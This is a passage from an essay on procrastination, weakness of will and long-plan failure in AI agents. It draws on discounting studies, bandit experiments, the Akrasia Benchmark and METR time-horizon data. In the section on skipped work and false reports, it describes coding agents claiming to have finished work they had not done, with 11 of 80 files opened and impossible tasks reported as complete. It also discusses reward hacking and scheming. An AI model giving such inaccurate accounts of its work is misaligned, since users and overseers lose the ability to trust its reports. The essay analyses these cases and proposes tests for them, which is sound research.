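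In another run, the agent gave more weight to distant rewards as it aged. It took only the small reward for about 100 steps, then began to follow the path and finished with 15,412 points. Lamont and colleagues detected no inconsistent actions. An observer who saw only the first half of this run might have mistaken it for procrastination too.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also put something off for ever without discounting the future. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent whose only goal is that someone should press a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step. It reasons as follows.

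1. Suppose that I don't press the button now.
2. At the next step I will either press it or have found a proof that someone will press it later anyway.
3. In both cases someone presses the button.
4. So it is fine for me not to press it now.

Every later self reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

This agent's preferences never change. Its mistake is in how it trusts its later selves. The third step relies on the next self's proof being correct, but that proof relies on the proof of the self after it, and so on without end. In the formal version, the agent acts only on what it can prove, and it has a rule that anything its successor can prove is true. If the successor uses the same proof system, then that system contains a rule that everything it can prove is true. Results by the logicians Kurt Gödel and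 Martin Löb imply that a system with such a rule, applied without restriction, is inconsistent, which means it can prove anything, including falsehoods.

Without that rule, the agent can't get past the second step, so it presses the button. But it also can't approve obviously safe improvements to its own program, because that too requires trusting what its successor will prove. Fallenstein and Soares are looking for an agent that trusts its successors enough to improve itself, but not so much that it leaves pressing the button to them.

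Using a different proof system for each successor doesn't automatically help. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox*, a December 2013 workshop note, presents a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an endless series of systems, each of which proves that the next is sound. Under the theorem, such systems can hold only in "nonstandard" models, which contain extra numbers that nobody could reach by counting. Roughly, the agents can prove that someone will eventually press the button, but the step at which this happens may never arrive.

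An obvious objection is that real agents don't have forever. If the chain of agents is finite, the last one presses the button because it has nobody to leave it to. A deadline has the same effect. Discounting also leads an agent to press the button, because a press tomorrow is then worth less than a press today and the fourth step no longer follows. If pressing has no downside, even a slight doubt that the next agent will do it is enough reason to press now.

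Fallenstein and Soares partly agree. They show that an agent that discounts future rewards can safely trust an endless line of successors to do at least as well as a default course of action, because it can settle such comparisons by looking at finite stretches of time. They also think the problem extends beyond formal proof, since almost the same paradox arises in a probabilistic system devised by Paul Christiano and others. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, have since worked on trust between successive agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs.

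The objection seems right about most practical cases. The paradox is a problem for anyone designing an agent that must justify its trust in an unlimited series of successors, but it gives little reason to expect today's agents to put off work, because they don't decide what to do by proving theorems about their successors. Several agents might each leave a job to another, as housemates do with the washing-up, but assigning the job to one of them with a deadline would normally fix that.

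### Present language models

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested language models with the kind of questions about money and delay that psychologists use with people. The models chose between $1,000 now and various sums one to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve. In larger models, the hyperbolic curve fitted better and the exponential curve fitted worse. This evidence suggests that scale alone would not make a model's preferences consistent over time.

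However, the language models tested discount later rewards less steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) measured the discount rate k in small Qwen models, where a reward D days away is worth 1/(1+kD) of its immediate value. The models' k was below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 a month from now is worth $87 or more today to the model and about $72 to a person. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found that the models clustered at the patient end. But four models' answers implied that they valued later money above earlier money, which makes no economic sense.

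Discount rates this low make everyday procrastination unlikely. At k = 0.005, the chore that brings a benefit of 16 a day later is worth 5.92 if done today and 5.89 if done tomorrow, so even a naive agent does it at once. Procrastination is more likely when the benefit is remote. A task that takes 10 in effort and brings a benefit of 50 a year later is worth about 7.7 if done today and 8.4 if done in three months, so a naive agent could put it off forever.

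The human rate of 0.013 also implies that people would do the 16-point chore immediately. But people often put off chores that are clearly worth doing, so their answers about money may be a poor guide to how they treat unpleasant work. The same may be true of language models, though it isn't clear what would count as unpleasant work for them.

Context may matter more than the shape of the discount curve. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested seven current models and found them patient at first, with median discount rates (k) between 0.0003 and 0.006. Wording that put the model under pressure raised k 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation, though three of the seven models showed no change. The same wording raised k 12.6-fold when it came as a follow-up in the same conversation as the first test. A 12.6-fold rise would take a model from 0.001 to roughly the human figure.

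A shift like this would violate Lattimore and Hutter's condition whatever the shape of the discount curve, because it changes the relative weight the agent gives to different future dates. An agent might plan in the morning to wait for a larger reward, then take a smaller, quicker one in the afternoon after an impatient message from a customer. However, the experiment measured stated choices and did not test whether an agent abandoned its own plan.

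Such answers also may not always express preferences. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline one to five years away, so only the $20,000 would arrive in time. The Qwen model they studied most closely chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order in which the options appeared. Leading commercial models chose correctly in 95–100% of cases.

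Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, let agents take one point at any of 20 steps, which ended the run, or wait until the end for two. The agents took the single point in about one in six of the 84,540 runs. Discounting does not explain the later failures well, because the larger reward gets closer with every step. An agent that was willing to wait at the start therefore has more reason to wait later, even if it discounts hyperbolically.

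The reasons the agents gave look more like imitation of people. They cited fatigue or boredom in about a fifth of their explanations for failures in the last six steps, although nothing in the task could tire a language model. Agents told to play a child mostly cited impulse or craving, while those playing an elderly person mostly weighed costs and benefits. The models were also small or old by 2026 standards, and Bogdanov and colleagues warn that the setting is not a proxy for real deployment.

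None of these experiments tests whether agents put off work. No published study seems to give an agent a demanding task, let it choose when to start and then record whether it keeps to its own schedule. The closest is perhaps *PM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents remember to do something later while busy with other tasks. Agents find this difficult, but they are forgetting rather than procrastinating, and a reminder would fix that. Luna's neglect of its attendance policy isn't a clear case of procrastination either, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that it planned to act on a certain day and then put it off.

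Researchers could test an agent for procrastination directly and without much difficulty. They could ask it to pick a day for a demanding task, then let it choose again when that day comes, with no new information. They could run the test both with and without a record of its earlier postponements. An agent that kept rescheduling only when it had no record would be naive in the economists' sense. Better notes might be enough to stop this, but they would not help an agent that kept rescheduling with the record in front of it.

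## Acting against one's own best judgement

A hyperbolic discounter that keeps postponing a chore does what it most prefers at each moment. People who put things off often describe something different, such as staying in front of the television while thinking that it would be better to get up and work. Philosophers call this *weakness of will*, or *akrasia*, which means doing one thing while judging that another available action is better. An agent could have this failing even if its preferences never changed over time, so giving it consistent preferences would not rule it out.

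### Davidson's puzzle

Philosophers usually start from Donald Davidson's 1970 definition of weakness of will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, a weak-willed agent does something intentionally, believes an alternative is open to it, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Someone whose sneeze throws their arm against a light switch isn't weak-willed, even if they had judged it best to leave the light off, because they didn't hit the switch intentionally.

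Such actions are puzzling because two plausible principles seem to rule them out.

1. If an agent wants to do A more than B, and believes it is free to do either, then it will do A if it does either of them intentionally.
2. If an agent judges that A would be better than B, then it wants to do A more than B.

Together these imply that nobody intentionally does B while judging A to be better. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare accepted that conclusion and held that people who seem to act against their judgement either can't help it or don't really hold the judgement. Someone who says "I know I ought to" may mean only that most people would say so.

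Davidson was certain that weak-willed actions happen, and he kept both principles. He distinguished a judgement about which action the reasons favour from a final verdict about which action is better. Hercule Poirot can observe that all the evidence points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it. Similarly, a weak-willed person can see that their reasons, taken together, favour getting up, but not reach the verdict that getting up is better. The second principle applies only to verdicts, so it doesn't imply that this person wants to get up more than they want to stay in bed.

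Many later philosophers think this leaves out the most striking cases. Michael Bratman imagines Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he has to be up early. Sam tells a friend that it would be best to abstain, and goes on drinking. He seems to have reached a judgement and to be ignoring it. Alfred Mele explains such cases by arguing that an agent can want something more strongly than they think it deserves, for example because the reward is close at hand.

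Mele's explanation requires a system, not necessarily a brain, in which one process evaluates the options and another, only partly controlled by the first, selects the action. In its reply to Cegłowski, MIRI assumed an agent that always takes the option it scores highest. Such an agent can't be weak-willed, but a language-model agent perhaps could be, since it can write down a judgement and then take an action that doesn't match it.

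### Abandoning a resolution

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that by weakness of will most people mean something other than acting against one's own best judgement. His account concerns *resolutions*, which are intentions formed to withstand an expected temptation. For example, a runner resolves on Monday to run on Tuesday because she expects to feel tired by then. She is weak-willed in Holton's sense if she skips the run because she feels tired, whatever she now thinks would be best, but not if she skips it because she has broken her leg. Holton's later definition, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, requires that the change of mind be unreasonable and a response to the inclinations that the resolution was meant to defeat.

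A person can have one failing without the other. If the runner convinces herself that rest would be better, she abandons her resolution without acting against her present judgement. Sam acts against his judgement but may never have resolved to stay sober. Holton and May later tested how people use the term and concluded in *What in the world is weakness of will?* that the ordinary idea is a loose cluster that fits neither definition exactly.

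Holton's version is easier to look for in an AI agent, because logs usually record what an agent planned and did, but not what it judged best when it acted. The office shopkeeper Claudius is a plausible example. It announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days, and customers' requests for discounts were what its plan had to withstand. Nobody knows whether Claudius still thought the codes were a bad idea when it handed them out, so it is unclear whether it was also weak-willed in Davidson's sense.

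However, breaking a plan does not by itself amount to giving in to temptation. Most of the plans in the experiments by Oota and colleagues were lists of steps that the models wrote without anticipating any temptation, so an agent that departs from such a list has not given in to one.

### A model that breaks its own rule

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied the knowing-doing gap in a game with a known right answer. Gemma 2 27B, a medium-sized Google model, had 50 presses to collect as much as it could from a set of buttons that paid out varying amounts. Some buttons paid more on average, and the model had to find out which. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine known as a "one-armed bandit". The player has to divide its presses between the button that has paid best so far and buttons it knows little about.

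One standard solution, the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, scores each button by its average payout plus a bonus that is larger for buttons with fewer presses. In a common version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number for that button. If one button has averaged 0.5 over 20 presses and another 0.3 over two, their scores are about 1.06 and 2.06, so the rule picks the second. Any button the player has never pressed ranks above both.

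Schmied and colleagues told the model to write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Over 64 games, the model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of these cases (the paper's introduction gives 64%), it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, even though it had calculated a higher score for one it had never pressed.

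This resembles weakness of will, since the model pressed one button when it could have pressed the other and had worked out that the rule favoured the other. But it isn't clear that the model judged the other button to be better. Hare might say that it was only reporting what the rule recommends, because the researchers had asked it to. Davidson's distinction raises another doubt. Schmied and colleagues counted the model as knowing the answer when it gave the right button the highest score, but it may have scored the buttons without concluding which was best. To match Sam's case, the model would have to write that the blue button is the best choice and then press the red one.

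Holton's definition fits less well, because the researchers chose the rule and the model did not adopt it to guard against an urge to press familiar buttons.

Breaking the rule did not always hurt performance. In games with 20 buttons, the larger models did better over 50 presses than the rule, which uses many presses to try every button once. Schmied and colleagues regard this as an artefact of the short games, and the rule should win in longer ones. Still, the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Alison McIntyre argue that people can be rational when they act against a mistaken judgement. Huckleberry Finn, for example, believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. An agent's trained habits may sometimes be a better guide than the reasoning it writes down, in which case more self-control would make it perform worse.

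### Follow-up studies in 2026

Later work makes weakness of will look like a less common explanation for the gap. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, which had traced the gap to several causes, paired each decision with factual questions about the same situation. In simulated household tasks, one fast-responding model answered the factual questions almost perfectly but often chose the wrong action. Giving it more facts did not close the gap, but telling it the next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points. A model that needs to be told what to do next knows the facts but hasn't worked out which action they support, so it isn't acting against its own best judgement.

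The same study cites earlier work by Press and colleagues on questions that take several steps. Models often answered every step correctly but got the combined question wrong. This gap did not shrink as models grew, because larger models improved faster at the single steps than at combining them. If much of the knowing-doing gap is of this kind, making models larger may not be enough to remove it, but the cause would be limited reasoning rather than weak will.

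*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the button test on small models, using three buttons. When its reasoning was correct, an ordinary Qwen model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) chose the correct action 41.6% of the time. A version trained to read scientific papers efficiently did so 50.3% of the time. But the two models reasoned correctly in only 13.7% and 16.5% of steps, and random presses would be correct a third of the time, so these figures are weak evidence about models that know what to do.

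*STOCKTAKE* (2026) makes a broader criticism. It studies agents that must notice hidden changes, such as a failing supplier, and act on them week after week. Earlier tests mostly examined single decisions, or compared the agent with an ideal player that could see information the agent could not. An agent may fall short of such a player only because it lacked that information. *STOCKTAKE* instead uses a reference player that lacks almost exactly the same information as the agent, so researchers can separate losses caused by misreading the situation from losses caused by failing to act on a correct reading.

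### Habits first, then a planner

In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests how an AI could become weak-willed. He starts from a common description of evolution, in which it first gave organisms fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light. Later it gave animals drives, such as hunger, and left them to find ways of satisfying these. People also make long-term plans, and Alexander guesses that willpower is what it feels like when the planning part of the mind competes with older instincts. Which one wins depends partly on built-in rules and partly on which has had better results in the past.

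Training might produce something similar in AI agents. A network first learns quick tricks and reflexes that raise its score. Later, some of these may combine into a planner that works out how to reach a goal. At first the planner is worse than the reflexes at most things, so the system mostly follows the reflexes and must learn when to follow each. As the planner improves, training should shift control towards it. But training may stop before the shift is complete, leaving situations in which the system can work out the better action but still follows a reflex.

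Alexander says he doesn't know how true this story is, but some of it matches what Schmied and colleagues found. Their smallest model, with two billion parameters, tended to copy whichever button appeared most often in the record of past presses, even when that button gave poor rewards. After many repetitions it did so 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that this habit comes from the text-prediction stage of training. The larger model had mostly lost it but still tended to choose familiar buttons that had given good rewards.

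They then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning, rewarding reasoning that led to high payouts. Both models lost less money afterwards, and the smallest tried more of the buttons. When a button had appeared only a few times in the record, the smallest model's tendency to copy it fell from 70% to 35%, though it still copied heavily when a button had appeared many times. In noughts and crosses, it went from losing almost every game against a strong search program to drawing. This is roughly what Alexander's account predicts when training continues. The paper's summary says reinforcement learning also narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but the support is indirect because the main experiments measured the gap in the largest model and trained only the smaller ones.

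Simpler remedies also worked. When the researchers made the models try every button once at the start, the largest almost matched the UCB rule. Small models trained on 32,000 games played by the rule also came close to it. The models failed in a specific way, by avoiding unfamiliar buttons, and the researchers could mostly correct this once they had identified it. That may be much harder when nobody knows in advance which habit will take over.

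One result from the grid-world experiments is evidence against explaining the agents' behavior as a simple contest between reflexes and a planner. Okcu and colleagues took the reasoning an agent had written for one decision, inserted it into another and forced the agent to act. The action followed the inserted reasoning, which should have made little difference if a separate set of reflexes usually decided. In those agents, at least, the written reasoning seems to influence what they do. The agents also became more certain of their choice around a particular point in their reasoning, which looks more like making up one's mind than giving in to an urge.

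Alexander's comparison also leaves out a difference between the two cases. Hunger and lust stay strong because evolution can't adjust a living person whose instincts get in the way. Developers, however, can keep training a model for as long as its reflexes lower its score, and can aim that training at the situations where those reflexes override its judgement. Alexander himself expects the failing to be temporary. He thinks AI systems that direct every action towards a single goal are possible and that "we'll probably get them eventually", though weak-willed ones may come first. He doesn't say how long that earlier period might last.

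### The Akrasia Benchmark

Yang (2025), in *The Seeds of Scheming*, tried to measure weakness of will directly. His Akrasia Benchmark has 132 questions with settled answers, on topics such as capital cities, sums and common misconceptions. A model first answers each question plainly. It then gets the question again in different words, again after about 250 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) of unrelated text, and again with a temptation to answer wrongly. This is a claim that many people give another answer, a multiple-choice decoy, or a leading question such as "It's not Paris, is it?" Yang counts a slip when a model that was right at first gets a later version wrong.

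| Model | Still correct when reworded | Still correct after a distraction | Still correct under temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 99% | 83–88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99–100% | 98–100% | 96–97% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 94–96% |

The ranges come from different ways of sampling the models' answers. Rewording and distraction made almost no difference, so the extra errors under temptation are probably not random noise. But all three models were small even by 2025 standards, and Yang admits that the benchmark is too easy. Among models with up to 405 billion parameters, larger ones were less swayed by claims about what many people say, slightly less swayed by decoys, and if anything slightly more swayed by leading questions.

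The benchmark's larger problem is that a slip may not be weakness of will. A model that answers "Paris" and then, after being told that many people say London, answers "London" may have changed its judgement because it gave weight to other people's opinions. That would be gullible, but it would not be acting against a judgement it still held. Weakness of will in Davidson's sense requires acting against a judgement while still holding it, but Yang's method compares answers given under different conditions. Holton's definition doesn't fit either, because the model hasn't resolved beforehand to resist misleading questions.

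Yang also asked 11 leading models whether scheming is the best course of action, all things considered, and all of them rejected it. Since some models have deceived people in controlled tests, he suggests that apparent scheming may be a lapse of self-control. But only four of the 11 models came from the study of scheming that he cites. A model's general opinion about scheming may also differ from its judgement about a particular action in a test, just as a politician who says that lying is wrong may still think a particular lie is worth telling. Yang's suggestion is not reassuring without evidence of what the models judged best while they were deceiving people.

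### Skipped work and false reports

By 2026 users had begun to call some agents lazy. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, relays a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, 80 files to check and fix one by one. It said all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. The story is third-hand and undated, and the log, which might show what the agent believed it had done, isn't public.

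Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, published a larger body of evidence in April 2026. Her audit of her team's use of Claude Code covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls (InfoQ, 2026). She complained that since February the agent had ignored instructions and claimed to have finished work that it had not. Her team used an automatic check for signs that the agent was giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for needless permission. TechRadar reports that the check found none in early March and about ten a day afterwards. Claw Times, citing The Register, adds that the average number of times the agent read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to two.

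The audit has weaknesses. It covers only one team, and Claude itself wrote the report, as PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* points out. Part of the apparent decline in reasoning may also have been a change in what users could see. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that a February update hid the model's reasoning from the screen without reducing it.

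Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, however, describes three real faults that the company found. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the agent sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 26 March it introduced a bug that deleted the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it was doing what it was doing. On 16 April it told the models to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. One broader test later showed that this instruction reduced quality by 3%. By 20 April the company had reversed or fixed all three.

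The lower effort setting fits the rise the audit found in early March well. The bug came too late to cause that rise but may have made things worse at the end of the month. The instruction to be brief can't have contributed, because it came after Laurenzo's complaint. None of the three explains a decline that began in February.

The models' weights did not change during these weeks, and Willison concluded that the fault lay in the software around them. Like tiredness in people, a lower effort setting might still expose a tendency that more reasoning would hold in check. But anyone who diagnosed weak will from the agent's conduct alone would have missed the changes that Anthropic had made. The deletion bug shows this especially clearly, because an agent that can't see its earlier reasoning may act against a judgement it made an hour ago without acting against any judgement it still holds.

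### Weak will, reward hacking or economy

There are three main explanations for why an agent might open 11 files but report opening 80. It might be weak-willed, judging that it should open the rest but not doing it. It might be *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended work. Or its training or settings might lead it to save computation.

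Yoshua Bengio gives the last two explanations in Nolan's article without separating them. He describes laziness as a form of reward hacking in which models take the path of least resistance, and also says that developers train models to solve problems without too much computation. The explanations can overlap, since a training score that penalises long answers can also reward cutting corners. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, describes how this might happen. Human graders tended to prefer longer answers, so models learned to write them. Long answers are expensive, so developers then pushed for shorter ones. If they push too far, models start to do less than users asked.

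Saving computation explains why the agent skipped files better than it explains why the agent falsely reported reading them all, since "I read 11 of the 80 files" takes no more computation to write than "I read all 80". Weak will doesn't explain the false report well either, because someone who knowingly gives up on a task can admit it. Reward hacking explains both if the graders in training saw only the final report, because claiming to have finished would then score well whether or not it was true.

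In another case, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent Codex sometimes claimed to have completed impossible tasks, including a request to change code that did not exist. Weakness of will can't explain why the agent didn't do that work, since nobody could have done it. But the agent could have said the task was impossible, and a training process that rewarded claims of success would discourage that. On the evidence so far, reward hacking seems the most likely explanation for false reports, and lower effort settings for at least part of the decline that Laurenzo measured. Forgetting could also explain false reports, because an agent that has lost its record of which files it opened might believe it had opened them all.

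Experiments could separate these explanations better than anecdotes can. Researchers could give an agent the 80 files many times, varying one condition at a time. If the agent skips files to save computation, a higher effort setting and a larger budget should make it open more of them, even if nobody checks. If the cause is reward hacking, the agent should do the work when it expects a program to count the files, and skip it when it expects someone to read only the report. For a stronger test, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with graders who read only the reports and one with graders who also check the logs. If reward hacking is the cause, false claims should become more common in the first copy than in the second. People also behave better under supervision, so a response to checking would not by itself rule out a weak will.

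To show that an agent is weak-willed, researchers need evidence of what it judges best just as it stops. Asking the agent might act as a reminder and change what it does next. Researchers could instead copy the agent as it begins its report, having opened only 11 files, and ask the copy whether it would be better to open the other 69 first. If the copy believes that it has already read them, the original has made a mistake. If the copy thinks that they aren't worth reading, the original is acting on its judgement. If the copy knows that it hasn't read them and says that it should, but the original still reports that the work is done, the original's case is close to that of Sam with his bottle.

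Even then, Hare's doubt would remain, because the copy might only be saying what it expects users to want. To test this, researchers could look for the same judgement inside the network, as Okcu and colleagues did with agents' beliefs. They could also check whether the copy, once asked, goes back and opens the files.

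## Why long plans break down

A plan can fail because it was a bad plan, because the agent dropped it, or because the agent made errors in carrying it out. Claudius, an AI agent that ran a shop in Anthropic's office, failed in all three ways within a month. It stocked up on metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid, which was a bad plan. It soon dropped its plan to end discount codes. Its plan to sell snacks and collect the money was reasonable, but it got one step wrong when, for a time, it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

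Procrastination and weakness of will explain only some dropped plans. An agent with neither could still fail often, because a long plan has many steps that can go wrong.

### Optimistic plans

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to expect one's own project to go better than similar projects usually do. They thought people predict by imagining how the project will unfold, and seldom ask how long similar ones took.

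In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students how long they would need to finish their honours theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 48.6 days, about a week less than they took.

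These students did finish the work, so they were wrong only about when they would finish. An optimistic estimate makes a plan fail only if the agent has a deadline or budget it can't exceed. An AI agent is more likely to run out of budget than time.

The fallacy also seems fairly easy to correct. In another experiment by Buehler and colleagues, students who had to connect their past experience with the current task were no longer too optimistic. Developers can build the same step into an agent's procedures. Anthropic did something similar when it made Claudius check delivery times before quoting them.

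Some evidence suggests that language models also misjudge their own work, though it concerns whether they will succeed more than how long they will take. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would complete a task. All were overconfident, and several became more so as they got further into multi-step tasks. Only some models lowered their estimates after seeing their own failures.

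### How small errors add up

Suppose a plan has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole plan. The plan then succeeds with probability pⁿ. If each step is 99% reliable, half of all attempts will have failed by about step 69. At 99.9%, half will have failed by about step 693.

| Steps in the plan | 99% per step | 99.9% per step | 99.99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
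| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

Sceptics about AI agents use this arithmetic to show that an agent which looks almost perfect on short tasks will nearly always fail at a plan with a thousand steps. Optimists use it to show that an improvement of less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.9%, makes the feasible plan ten times as long. Both calculations are correct. People therefore can't infer much about long plans from an impression that an agent is "very reliable", because the difference between 99% and 99.9% is hard to notice in everyday use.

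An agent can often notice a mistake and undo it. If an agent that is 99% reliable on each step catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an error uncorrected, so it is as likely to complete a long plan as an agent that is 99.9% reliable and never checks its work. Errors also aren't independent, since one wrong assumption at the start can spoil every later step, and one mistake can make the next more likely.

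### A constant rate of failure

Most of the data on how success rates fall as tasks get longer comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave AI agents the same tasks. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. The agent may need much more or less time.

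*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple explanation of these results. It suggests that an agent runs the same risk of failing for each minute that a person would need to do the task. The chance of success would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon would be the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day would have a 50% chance of completing one day's work and a 25% chance of completing two days' work. We would expect this pattern if a long task were a chain of short ones, all of them necessary, and agents rarely recovered from mistakes.

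Under the model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.322, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the original data, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, fits a constant failure rate much worse. METR first measured its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, so Opus 4.5 failed on short tasks more often than its success on long ones would suggest. Either failure is more likely near the beginning of a task, or some tasks are much harder than others of the same length.

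Ord had already noticed that people don't fit the constant-rate model. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord says the model predicts 6.25% at 12 hours, but that seems to be an error. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, which gives about 0.4%, so the gap is wider than the paper suggests. This may be because people are better at repairing earlier mistakes. But the human results also pool people of different ability, and the strongest would account for a growing share of the successes as tasks got longer.

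### Does an agent get safer as it goes?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a slightly more general formula, the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to model the lifetimes of machine parts. It adds a number, κ (kappa), that sets how the risk of failure changes over time. The risk is constant when κ = 1, as in Ord's model. Above 1 it rises, as with a part that wears out. Below 1 it falls, so an agent that gets through the start of a task will probably finish it.

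Every model had a value below 1. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a value of about 0.37. The table applies the formula to three agents that all have a 50% horizon of four hours.

| Length of task | Constant risk (κ = 1) | κ = 0.6 | Human value (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
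| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A lower κ is therefore bad for short tasks and good for long ones. Hamilton found no link between κ and model size. Bigger models failed less often at every task length, but their risk of failing did not fall more steeply as a task went on. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the estimates are noisy and the weaker models failed almost immediately.

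Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), writing that agents probably don't have a constant rate of failure after all. He remains puzzled by Opus 4.5. Its two horizons would be easy to explain if its κ were unusually low, at about 0.48 by the Weibull formula, but Hamilton's estimate of its κ was similar to those for other agents. Ord also finds that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, though the two fit the data about equally well.

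Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a failure rate that falls over time across many tasks cannot show that agents settle into a task as people do. If half of all tasks carried a 50% risk of failure in every hour and the other half carried 5%, agents would fail on 27.5% of the tasks in the first hour, 20.5% of the remaining ones in the second and 14.8% of the rest in the third. The overall rate would fall even though the risk within each task stayed the same, because most of the surviving attempts would be on easy tasks. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

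Zhao addresses this by looking at repeated attempts at the same task. If the risk of failure stays constant during a task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at an equally hard two-hour task. If the risk falls over time, succeeding twice at the one-hour task is less likely, because both attempts have to get through the riskier start. If the risk rises, it is more likely. In METR's older results, five leading models succeeded twice in a row more often than they would if the risk were constant or falling. In the newer results, the conclusion depends on how METR obtained its figures for how long the tasks take people.

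This reverses Hamilton's conclusion, but only under assumptions that Zhao says can't be verified from the data. These include that a long task behaves like a short one that continues, and that hard tasks are equally common at every length. Zhao also offers a less dramatic reading, that human working time is only a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI.

That reading has some support. Zhao cites a figure from Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In 83% of cases, an agent's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. An agent that fails the same task every time probably can't do something the task requires, rather than having bad luck at one step in a hundred. If so, accumulating error poorly explains many failures on METR's tasks, and trying again would not help with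 those.

### Execution with the plan supplied

Researchers can avoid this problem by lengthening one task and scoring every step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) did this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any error was an error of execution. The researchers gave a model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total.

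Models that were almost perfect on a single turn still failed over many turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even when both did the first turn well. Accuracy per step also fell as the run went on, so the risk of failing at each step rose, the opposite of what Hamilton inferred from METR's tasks.

Part of the reason was that earlier mistakes led to later ones. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors afterwards than with a clean record of the same length, so the length of the text (a limit discussed in the next section) can't be the whole explanation. The likely cause is that language models continue the patterns in their input, including patterns of errors. People who botch the first half of a job sometimes get careless about the second, usually because they are discouraged, but the experiment's result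 can be explained without assuming that the models were discouraged.

Making the models larger did not remove this effect, but letting them reason before each answer did. Models trained to reason this way also completed far more steps in a single turn, with the best of them, a version of GPT-5, completing more than 1,000. This is strong evidence that one kind of execution failure can be fixed, but weaker evidence about real projects, where the agent has to work out the next step for itself and notice whether the last one went wrong.

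### Drifting off course

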